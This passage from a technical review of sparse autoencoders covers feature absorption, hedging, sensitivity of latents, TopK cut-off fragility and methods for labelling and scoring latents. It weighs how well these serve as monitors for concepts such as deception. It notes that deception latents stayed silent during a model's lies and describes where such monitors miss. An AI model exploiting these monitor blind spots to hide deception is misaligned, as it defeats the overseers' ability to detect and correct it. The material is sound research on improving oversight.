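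None of the Gemma Scope SAEs matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents per token tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with many active latents tended to have the reverse. The researchers combined precision and recall into F1, a score that is high only when both are high. F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best number differed between letters.

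One latent in layer 3 appeared to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Another latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore added about as much "starts with S" to the activation as the first latent would have.

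Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model used this information. Removing the "short" latent weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other latent. They then removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the part of the "short" latent that lies along the probe's direction.

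The researchers measure this with an absorption rate. A letter can also split harmlessly, for example into one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l, so they first collect all the latents that noticeably improve detection of the letter. They then look for words that the probe gets right but on which none of these latents fires. They count such a word as absorbed if some other latent clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer and points partly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe gets right.

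Absorption rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other small models. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working at about layer 18 of 26, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so removing latents at the word has little effect.

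It is much harder to tell how much a "deception" latent misses than how much a spelling latent misses, because deception has no equivalent of a known first letter to check against. Absorption might be one reason why deception-labelled latents stayed silent during most of the lies in the party game described earlier, but the first-letter results can't show whether it is. Adding the absorbing latents to the watch list is also difficult. For "starts with S", they may be latents for dozens of individual words, and nothing in the label "short" indicates that the latent also encodes spelling.

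In the dog example, a monitor could instead measure the activation along p. The reconstruction of a text about labradors is still p + c, so it contains "dog" at full strength even though the "dog" latent is at zero. The monitor would therefore detect "dog". However, it would be a probe, and it would pick up interference from every other feature whose direction overlaps with p.

### Hedging

Narrower dictionaries have less absorption, but their latents are prone to activate when their concept is absent. Suppose an SAE has room for a "dog" latent but not a "leash" latent, and 30% of texts about dogs mention a leash. If the "dog" latent points exactly along "dog", the SAE never reconstructs the leash component, and its average squared error is 0.30. Tilting the latent about 20 degrees towards "leash" reduces the error to 0.19, the lowest possible if there is no sparsity penalty and leashes seldom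 appear without dogs. The latent then has a value of about 0.94 on a dog without a leash and 0.35 on a leash without a dog, so a low threshold would cause false alarms.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, call this mixing of correlated features hedging. They attribute it to the squared-error loss when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, and they expect every SAE for a language model to be that narrow. When they strengthened the correlations between features in artificial data, their SAEs explained more of the variance, but the latents became slightly worse at detecting individual features. A wider dictionary gives "leash" its own latent, but it also creates more specific latents that can absorb general ones, so changing the width reduces one fault and increases the other.

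### Latents that miss look-alike text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a broader test than the first-letter one. It works for any latent that fires often enough. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired, mostly those that activated it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI language model, and asked for ten new passages with the traits the originals shared. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. They left the latent's label out of the prompt because, in early trials, including a label made the new passages less likely to activate the latent.

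Tian and colleagues began with a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 1 million latents. They measured a latent's sensitivity as the share of text written to resemble its own examples that activated it. Most of the latents they scored had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents that looked easiest to interpret, with labels that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less.

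A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations. The researchers checked this with a blinded test of 102 passages. Human annotators, including at least one author, saw several of a latent's examples and one further passage, without knowing where that passage came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent to be indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. Poor imitations are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, although a few of the lowest scores may come from passages that began with the key word and so gave the model no context.

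Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents had average sensitivities of 92% to 94%, while those with 1 million had averages of 85% to 87%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the latents fired. They also reported that sensitivity fell with dictionary size in each of seven SAE designs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of up to 65,000 latents.

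These averages leave out many latents. The researchers excluded any latent for which they found fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that fired on fewer than 90% of its own examples once those were shortened to about 20 tokens. Of the 10,000 latents sampled from the first SAE, only 2,061 remained. Across Gemma Scope, the share excluded rose from 51% at a width of 65,000 to 79% at 1 million. Among the smaller SAEs, where about 36% were excluded, average sensitivity was 83% before the second filter and 98% after it.

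The filter is reasonable if the aim is to separate missed concepts from missing context. However, it removes latents that depend on a longer passage, probably including a latent for a lie that contradicts something said a page earlier. The results therefore apply mainly to latents that respond to short, fairly common patterns.

A high sensitivity doesn't rule out absorption either. None of the example passages for the absorbed "dog" latent would mention a labrador, and the prompt doesn't ask for new kinds of variation, so the generated passages would seldom mention one. The latent could therefore have a sensitivity near 100% but a recall of 70%. Sensitivity measures how reliably a latent fires on text like its examples, while recall also depends on how much of the labelled concept such text represents.

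### Width or active budget

Wider SAEs often have larger active budgets too, so comparing published dictionaries can confuse the effects of width and budget. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, separated these effects by training 27 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, with three seeds for each combination of three widths and three budgets.

The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase each text, checked that the meaning was the same, and counted how often a latent active on the original was also active on the paraphrase. They focused on latents they call rare, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Each figure in the table is an average over the three settings of the other factor.

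| Setting | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 64.5% |
| k = 64 | 59.1% |
| k = 128 | 49.7% |
| Width 3,072 | 57.5% |
| Width 6,144 | 58.9% |
| Width 12,288 | 57.0% |

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered sensitivity by 14.8 percentage points. Sensitivity varied by only 1.9 points across the three widths and was highest at the middle one. The larger k also improved reconstruction, reducing squared error from 1.35 to 0.89 at the greatest width. Choosing among these SAEs by reconstruction error would therefore have favored the k with the lowest sensitivity.

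### The cutoff margin

Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to how a TopK SAE selects latents. An active latent's margin is how far its encoder score lies above the cut-off for the top k. Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.1, 1.20 and 1.15. The third latent is active with a margin of 0.05. If a paraphrase raises the fourth score by 0.1, the third latent drops out even though its own score has not changed.

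In this account, a larger k puts the cut-off further down the ranking, where scores lie closer together. Huang and colleagues found that the last accepted score and the first rejected one were within 0.01 of each other on 10% of texts at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128. These shares hardly changed with width.

The margin also predicted which latents would drop out. When the researchers sorted firings into eight groups by margin, 94% of the group nearest the cut-off disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of the farthest group. They found a similar pattern in a JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where each latent has its own threshold and doesn't need to rank above other latents to fire. There, 62% of the firings nearest the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of those farthest from it.

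Crowding is a weaker explanation when k is large, though. After selecting the top k, the SAE sets any negative score to zero, and at a large k the score at the cut-off is often negative. Only latents with positive scores then fire, and crowding at position k makes no difference. Huang and colleagues describe a latent that fell from rank 128 to rank 155 when a paraphrase changed "transcends language" to "surpasses language barriers". They warn that latents in such examples often had a negative score on the original text, so this one may never have been active. The evidence that weak firings are fragile is therefore stronger than the evidence that crowding causes the loss.

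### Whether the two studies conflict

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width, while Huang and colleagues found almost no effect of width and a large effect of the active budget. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Look-alike passages | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M | GPT-2 small |
| SAE design | JumpReLU for the widest, seven designs for the rest | TopK |
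| Widths compared | About 4,000 to 1 million | 3,072 to 12,288 |
| Latents scored | At least 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and able to fire on shortened text | Active on 0.5% to 5% of activations |
| New text | Written to activate the latent strongly | Reworded from any text on which the latent fires |
| Input to the SAE | One token at a time | The average activation of a text |

The results for width are compatible because the drop of about seven points occurred between 65,000 and 1 million latents, and the widest dictionary in the other experiment had 12,288. Tian and colleagues' averages hardly change at smaller widths. For Gemma 2 2B, they are 98.4% at about 4,000 latents, 98.2% at 16,000, and between 97.8% and 98.6% at 65,000, depending on the design.

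Huang and colleagues also found that rare latents were slightly less sensitive in a larger dictionary. On Gemma 2 9B, with k fixed at 64, their sensitivity fell from 67.2% to 64.7% when the width rose from 16,384 to 65,536. The share of texts with a crowded cut-off did not change, so crowding doesn't explain this decline.

The two studies had opposite results on how the number of active latents affects sensitivity. In Tian and colleagues' study, SAEs of a given width had slightly higher sensitivity when more latents were active. They write that sensitivity rises with "sparsity", but the quantity they plot under that name is L0, the number of active latents. In the paraphrase experiment, more active latents meant much lower sensitivity.

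SAE design can't be the whole explanation. JumpReLU doesn't cap the number of active latents as TopK does, but Tian and colleagues saw a noisier version of the same upward trend across designs that included TopK. The choice of latents probably matters more. In an SAE with 1 million latents and about 107 active per token, the average latent fires on roughly one token in 10,000. The least frequent latents that Huang and colleagues scored fire 50 times as often as that. In their GPT-2 SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128, about 8,800 of the 11,900 latents in use fired too seldom to be included even in the "rare" category.

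Raising k also changes which latents are in the "rare" group. The average latent fires more often, so some latents that fired too rarely to be included at k = 32 enter the group at k = 128. A larger k also allows weaker firings, which are the easiest to lose. Tian and colleagues used mostly strong examples and asked for text that would activate the latent strongly, so their test would detect few of those losses. It might instead show a benefit, since a larger k makes the SAE less likely to absorb general latents.

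Both results could therefore be true, because a larger active budget may keep strong firings reliable while adding many weak ones that a paraphrase can remove. An alarm threshold well above zero would filter out most of the weak firings. This is a conjecture, because neither team applied the other's test to its own SAEs.

The paraphrase figures are also a poor estimate of a live monitor's error rate. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of up to 64 tokens into one vector before running the SAE, although both the SAE's training and a live monitor use single tokens. The scores also depended heavily on the choice of texts. The same five SAEs scored 58.5% on 148 text pairs and 46.7% on 1,712 new pairs, a gap almost as large as the effect of the active budget.

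### Latents compared with known features

Researchers can't list the features that an SAE ought to find in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child can occur only when its parent does and siblings can't occur together. Some features are correlated, and the full set ranges from very common features to rare ones. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

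They trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents each, matched every latent to the known feature with the closest direction, and scored it as a detector of that feature. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, with 98% precision and 97% recall. Every feature in these data is a direction, as the theory behind SAEs assumes, so the shortfall can't come from features of another shape, such as the circles discussed earlier.

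Increasing the active budget raised recall and lowered precision, as it had for first letters. This agrees with the finding that a larger budget makes latents fire on more instances of their concept, but it does not test whether they still fire when the text is paraphrased.

Reconstruction quality was again a poor predictor of latent quality. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the lowest reconstruction error but were among the poorer detectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance while their F1 fell, because they were using accidental overlaps between features to rebuild the activations.

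The benchmark cannot predict the F1 of a latent in a real model, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they depend on each other. The SAEs were also deliberately given fewer latents than there were features, which encourages hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider the benchmark a minimum requirement, since a design that fails even when the assumptions hold is unlikely to work when they don't.

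### Repairs

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by training a small inner dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. Suppose the inner dictionary contains the "dog" latent but not the labrador latent, which is only in the full dictionary. If the "dog" latent is silent on p + c, the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires with a value of 1, the error is 1. Staying silent still improves sparsity, but it now increases the inner dictionary's reconstruction error.

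Matryoshka SAEs help with detecting known features and, as described in the previous section, limit absorption in real models. However, their reconstruction is worse, and many latents never fire when only a few can be active at once. They also don't solve the sensitivity problem. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as they grew wider. On Gemma 2 2B at a width of 65,000, the Matryoshka design had the lowest average sensitivity of the seven designs before filtering, at 78%, and the filter removed half of its latents.

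An SAE can also be trained on pairs of paraphrases. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Paraphrase consistency rewards the SAE for activating the same latents on both texts, while contrastive alignment pulls the two representations together. They also tested methods for widening the gap at the cut-off, including a global margin penalty that pushes the lowest accepted score away from the highest rejected one.

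Their own method, pairwise rank stabilization, deals with individual latents. For each latent that is active on the original text, it compares the latent's score on the paraphrase with a weighted average of the scores just below the cut-off, which belong to the latents most likely to displace it. The loss rises if the latent's score doesn't exceed this average by a set amount. The table gives results for an SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

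| Training objective | Sensitivity of rare latents | Squared error | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 58.5% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 65.5% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment | 50.5% | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin penalty | 42.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 70.7% | 0.888 | 96.7% |

The global margin penalty halved the share of texts with a crowded cut-off, but it quadrupled the squared error and reduced sensitivity. Rank stabilization left the cut-off as crowded as before and changed only which latents were above it. Its gain of 12.3 points is somewhat inflated, because the researchers measured it on the same texts they used to choose its settings. On new texts, the gain was 8.8 points.

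The method helped much less on other models. It produced a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5 1.5B, where sensitivity was already 93%, and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues point out that the cut-off was much less crowded on Gemma, so the method had less to repair.

Part of the gain on GPT-2 may also come from latents firing more readily on any text. The share of rare latents that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 45.2% to 50.7%. The difference between the two shares, which reflects how well the latents' activity separates related from unrelated text, grew by only one percentage point.

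The 45% is surprisingly high for latents that fire on at most 5% of activations, and averaging each text into one vector may be the reason. A test on single tokens, with unrelated text included, would show whether the method improves a monitor's recall without lowering its precision.

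## How features are labelled and how labels are scored

A label is a guess about when a latent fires, based on a small sample of its firings. A large dictionary needs millions of labels, so researchers use language models to write and test them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted it to SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and released their code.

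### Writing the label

Suppose that latent 4,071 in some dictionary fires on the digits of any telephone number. It fires most strongly on toll-free numbers in advertisements and more weakly on private numbers in emails. The researchers don't know this yet. In the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, they would find out as follows:

1. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each latent fires.
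2. They pick 40 passages of 32 tokens each on which latent 4,071 fires, such as "Order today on 1-800-555-0142" and "my new mobile is 07700 900461".
3. They put marks around the tokens on which it fires, so that the first passage becomes "Order today on «1-800-555-0142»", and list the strength of each firing underneath.
4. They show the passages to a language model, the explainer, and ask for a concise description of the pattern. The explainer answers "telephone numbers".
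5. They give this label to another model, the scorer, with passages that the explainer has not seen. The scorer predicts where the latent fires, and the researchers compare its predictions with the real firings.

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to label latents and estimated that labelling a million of them would cost about $200. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, did not score much higher than Llama's, and both models' labels scored about as well as labels written by a person.

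The choice of passages in step 2 affects the label more. If the researchers take only the 40 strongest firings of latent 4,071, every passage is an advertisement with a toll-free number, and the explainer will probably write "toll-free numbers". Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing passages on more than 500 latents. Labels based on the strongest firings were concise and good for ruling out text on which the latent did not fire, but they missed many of the weaker firings. Labels based on the whole range covered more of the firings but were sometimes too broad to mean much.

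Another option is to show the explainer examples of text that the label should exclude. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give it ten random phrases on which the latent fires and ten on which it doesn't. They reused existing labels for a Goodfire SAE in most of their work. But when they compared the outputs of different language models, they wrote new labels for the 200 latents with the largest differences before drawing conclusions, in case the old labels were bad.

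Some latents have no label. About 4,000 of the 65,536 latents in the Goodfire dictionary had none, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is because the company had removed many of the harmful features, which a safety monitor would need. Other latents fire too rarely to be labelled. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the latents in an average layer never fired in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues collected. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the share was 1%. Paulo and colleagues also expect poor labels for latents that depend on long passages, because the explainer receives only 32 tokens at a time.

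### Scoring the label

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The scorer reads the label and predicts how strongly the neuron or latent will fire on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real strengths, which is 1 for a perfect match in proportion and 0 for no relation. Here is how two labels for latent 4,071 would do on a short passage, counting each word or group of digits as one token:

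| | Call | 555 | 0142 | before | 9 | am | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strength | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Predicted from "telephone numbers" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "numbers" | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.69 |

The broader label loses points only because the passage contains a time of day. If the passage ended in "before noon", the two labels would have the same score. Because simulation is expensive, researchers usually simulate a few passages per latent, with the strongest firings overrepresented. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulation costs about five times as much as their own methods if the scorer predicts all the tokens at once, and nearly 30 times as much if it predicts them one by one. The score also depends on the scorer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B.

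Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly help distinguish text that activates a latent from text that doesn't, since a typical latent is inactive nearly all the time. Two of their scores test this directly. In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which activate the latent. In fuzzing, it reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

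Detection can't show whether a label names the right part of a passage. If latent 4,071 fired on the word "call" before each number instead of on the digits, "telephone numbers" would still pick out many of the right passages. Fuzzing would expose that error, but it can give a high score to a label that names the right tokens and omits their context. "Digits" would score well if the wrongly marked tokens were all ordinary words. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores.

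People also rated how well 81 labels fitted about 700 passages. Fuzzing agreed best with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Two scores that take less compute agreed much less. One measures how much a label helps a language model predict the passage (0.34), and the other measures how similar the label and the passage are according to a text-embedding model (0.32).

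Researchers don't always calculate these scores the same way. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines detection and fuzzing scores as an AUC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Other researchers report the share of passages that the scorer classifies correctly, so a score of 0.9 may not mean the same thing in two papers.

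In another method, a language model writes new text that fits the label, and the researchers check whether the latent fires on it. This exposes labels that are too broad, such as "numbers" for latent 4,071, which would not fire on most text about numbers. It doesn't expose labels that are too narrow, such as "toll-free numbers", because the latent would fire on every passage written to fit that label, even though the label leaves out most of what the latent responds to.

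In early trials of their sensitivity test, Tian and colleagues got fewer firings when they added automatic labels to the prompt. After reading samples, they attributed the drop, probably correctly, to labels that were sometimes too general and imprecise. They also point out that a failure in such a test could mean either that the label is wrong or that the latent has missed text it should fire on.

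All these scores concern the text that makes a latent fire, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and these places have little else in common, so its label had a detection score of only 0.6.

For such latents they propose intervention scoring. The researchers change the latent's value while the model is writing, and a scorer then estimates how probable the label is, given the text:

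    S = average of log p(label | text written with the change)
        − average of log p(label | text written without it)

A positive intervention score means the intervention made the text fit the label better. A strong enough intervention can make almost any model repeat one theme, which would be easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount. Intervention scores tended to be slightly higher for latents with low fuzzing scores. A label with a high intervention score describes the effect of forcing the latent to fire, but it may not describe the text on which the latent fires by itself. An operator reading an alarm would need to know whether the label describes the latent's effect or the text that activates it.

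### How a wrong label gets a high score

A test is easy if its positive examples are the latent's strongest firings and its negative examples are random text. Suppose a latent's 50 strongest firings are all on toll-free numbers in advertisements. Of 50 random passages on which it does not fire, five contain some other number and four are advertisements. The label "numbers" would be correct for 95 of the 100 passages and "advertisements" for 96, although both labels are too broad.

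A harder test uses 50 firings from the whole range of strengths. Ten are toll-free numbers in advertisements, five are other telephone numbers in advertisements, and 35 are private numbers in emails. The 50 negative examples are all near misses: 25 dates and order numbers outside advertisements, 15 advertisements with prices, and ten advertisements without any number. The table shows how many passages of each kind a perfect scorer would accept under four labels.

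| Label | Easy: firings accepted | Easy: silent passages accepted | Easy: accuracy | Hard: firings accepted | Hard: silent passages accepted | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone numbers (correct) | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Numbers (too broad) | 50 | 5 | 95% | 50 | 40 | 60% |
| Toll-free numbers (too narrow) | 50 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 60% |
| Advertisements (correlated) | 50 | 4 | 96% | 15 | 25 | 40% |

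All four labels score at least 95% on the easy test, but "advertisements" does worse than chance on the hard one. The narrow label, "toll-free numbers", would probably do the most harm in a monitor for personal data, because an operator who saw it would ignore an alarm about somebody's private number.

The equal numbers of positive and negative examples also inflate the broad label's precision. In the easy test, the label fits 55 passages and the latent fires on 50 of them, a precision of 91%. In live text, of every 1,000 passages, perhaps one contains a telephone number and 100 contain some other number. The label then fits 101 passages, but the latent fires on only one of them, so the precision is about 1%.

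Splitting makes it even easier for labels to score well against random text. If an explainer labelled all eleven latents that split from a broader one "San Francisco", each label could score nearly 100% against random text, which seldom mentions the city, without distinguishing its latent from the other ten. This might partly explain why Paulo and colleagues found higher scores for wider dictionaries, since a narrow latent is easier to tell apart from random text even if its label is imprecise.

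A label should therefore also distinguish its latent from similar ones, as Lamsiyah and colleagues require for their highest rating. They cite McCann (2026), who checks whether one label also fits unrelated latents, and Ma and colleagues (2025), who revise labels in response to counterexamples.

The automatic scores can also be too low. Tian and colleagues looked at latents that fired reliably on new text but had labels with low scores, and found that most seemed easy to interpret. They attributed the low scores mainly to noise in the scoring.

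### Scores for random networks and random dictionaries

According to Paulo and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) showed that the scores then in use were a poor guide to how well a label predicts the effect of changing a neuron. Later researchers asked whether labels would still score well if the network had learned nothing.

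*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained model. Scores were near chance only in a control where a token received a new random vector each time it appeared.

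A random network can produce latents with accurate labels because it still receives text. If the input is a sum of a few feature directions, Dz, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives WDz, a sum of the same few features along new directions. An SAE can recover some of these features. For example, a latent might fire on every "bank", and the label "the word 'bank'" would be correct. Heap and colleagues give this as one possible explanation and suggest another, that random networks make their input sparser, but they don't decide between the two.

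They found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how a latent's firing is spread over different tokens. If p_t is token t's share of the latent's total activation, the spread is the entropy:

    H = −Σ p_t ln p_t

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of zero, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of about 1.39. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which is expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens.

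The scores did distinguish trained from random networks in smaller models. Heap and colleagues found relatively low scores for random versions of the 70-million-parameter model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen a clear gap in a one-layer transformer. But the scores failed to distinguish them in the largest model tested, and the models that companies would monitor are much larger.

The result shows that a high average score doesn't establish that an SAE has found something the model learned. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong, and Heap and colleagues explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs capture more in a trained model than in a random one. An operator who wants to know when a certain word or kind of number appears could rely on an accurate label even if the network were random. For "deception", the operator needs a label that refers to something the model has worked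 out about the text, beyond the presence of words such as "lie" and "trick".

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of about 74,000 latents. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 latents from each dictionary, using up to 15 of each latent's strongest firings. It then used each label to classify 50 passages on which the latent fired at various strengths and 50 random passages on which it did not fire. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for a version in which every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point.

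This is weaker evidence against the labels than it appears from the two numbers. A label describes when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and in that version the encoder was free to learn. The limit on the decoder was also loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random starting point is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a direction within the limit can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature.

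In another version, the encoder was random and fixed, and the SAE could learn only the thresholds and the decoder. This comes closest to testing whether a label can score well when the conditions for firing are arbitrary. Only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7, though that is a lot for random directions. Passages that lie far along the same direction in a trained model's activation space probably resemble each other in some way, and an explainer can often describe the resemblance.

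Korznikov and colleagues also searched each dictionary for the single latent that best detected a known concept, such as a text's sentiment or programming language. With an active budget of 225, the best latents were 70% accurate in both the trained dictionary and one with fixed random decoder directions, and 65% accurate in one with a random encoder. The researchers explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept by chance. Anyone who picks a latent for a watch list by its performance on a set of examples therefore needs to test it on new ones.

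Korznikov and colleagues say their work critiques how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They suggest that a new SAE design should have to beat their random versions by a wide margin. Paulo and colleagues made a similar comparison for intervention scoring. Labels for a trained SAE scored differently from labels for a randomly initialised SAE and from real labels assigned to the wrong latents.

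### Several descriptions for one latent

If a latent responds to several kinds of text, one short label will either leave some of them out or become too vague. PRISM, a method from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), writes five descriptions instead. For each neuron or latent, it collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% by average activation, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describe each group. An earlier project had classed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM's descriptions of that neuron include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

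The researchers scored each description by generating text from it and comparing the activation on that text with the activation on control text. The table gives the AUC for the best of the five descriptions, the average of the five, and the single description from a comparison method. The comparison method is that of Bills and colleagues for GPT-2 XL and the output-centric method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) for the other models.

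| | Best of five | Average of five | One description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The gain on neurons is large but comes partly from having five attempts. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, while the average was 0.52, close to chance. The 0.85 should therefore be compared with 0.65, which leaves a gain of 0.20. An operator who sees five descriptions beside an alarm also cannot tell which is best, and the average description was hardly better than the single one.

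PRISM brought no gain on SAE latents. This may be because it had less to separate, at least in Gemma Scope. The five descriptions of a latent there resembled each other more than in any other set tested. Extra descriptions can't help much with a latent that responds to one thing. They also wouldn't make a description more specific if all five were too broad.

The table seems to contradict Paulo and colleagues, who found that labels for SAE latents scored much higher than labels for neurons, but the tests were different. Paulo and colleagues took short passages around individual firings and asked a model to recognise them from the label. PRISM chooses excerpts of up to 512 tokens by their average activation, which favours neurons that are active on much of a text over latents that fire on one word. Its score also requires the latent to fire on newly written text, so a broad label or low sensitivity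 would reduce it. A recognition test against random text would not reliably detect either fault. The higher scores of SAE latents may therefore depend partly on the choice of test.

### Labels from the decoder direction

Every new dictionary normally needs the whole labelling procedure again, since its latents are different. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, try to avoid this by training a language model to name a latent from its decoder direction, without any example text. They add the direction to the model's own activations while it reads a fixed request for an explanation:

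    h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the activation at one token of the request, v is the latent's decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at the tokens where they add this direction, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength. They then train the layers after this point to produce the latent's existing label. The training labels come from Neuronpedia, a public collection of automatically generated labels. A language model first removes the vague or badly supported ones.

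Meng and colleagues tested the method on latents they had kept out of training. A language model judged whether each new label agreed with the one on Neuronpedia. The best results came from layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The table shows the share of latents on which the two labels agreed. The strict filter keeps only latents with the best-supported labels. The low-numbered latents are the ones that this dictionary's Matryoshka training prioritizes.

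| Training labels | Normal filter | Strict filter | Strict filter, low-numbered latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

The improvement over the untrained model shows that a decoder direction contains a good deal of information about a latent's meaning. Without further training, the trained model also reached 56% to 66% agreement on a narrower dictionary for the same layer. It did worse in later layers. After training on 24,000 labels, agreement on the normally filtered latents was 51% in layer 16 and 27% in layer 53. Each setting had only one training run, so the amount of random variation is unknown.

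Agreement with the Neuronpedia labels is an imperfect measure of accuracy because those labels are themselves automatic guesses. For one latent, Neuronpedia has "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model wrote "forever". The strongest firings are all on the word "forever", so the new label is probably better, although a judge could count it as a disagreement. A model trained on these labels may also learn to repeat their mistakes, which could then count as agreement. The test sets contain only latents whose labels passed the filter, and agreement on an unfiltered sample would probably be lower. Meng and colleagues advise against treating the results as verified descriptions.

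A further problem for a monitor is that the decoder direction doesn't determine when a latent fires. In the absorption example, the "dog" latent keeps the decoder direction p but doesn't fire on labradors. A model that reads only the decoder would label it "dogs", just as it would if the latent fired on every dog.

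## Whether labels hold on new text and updated models

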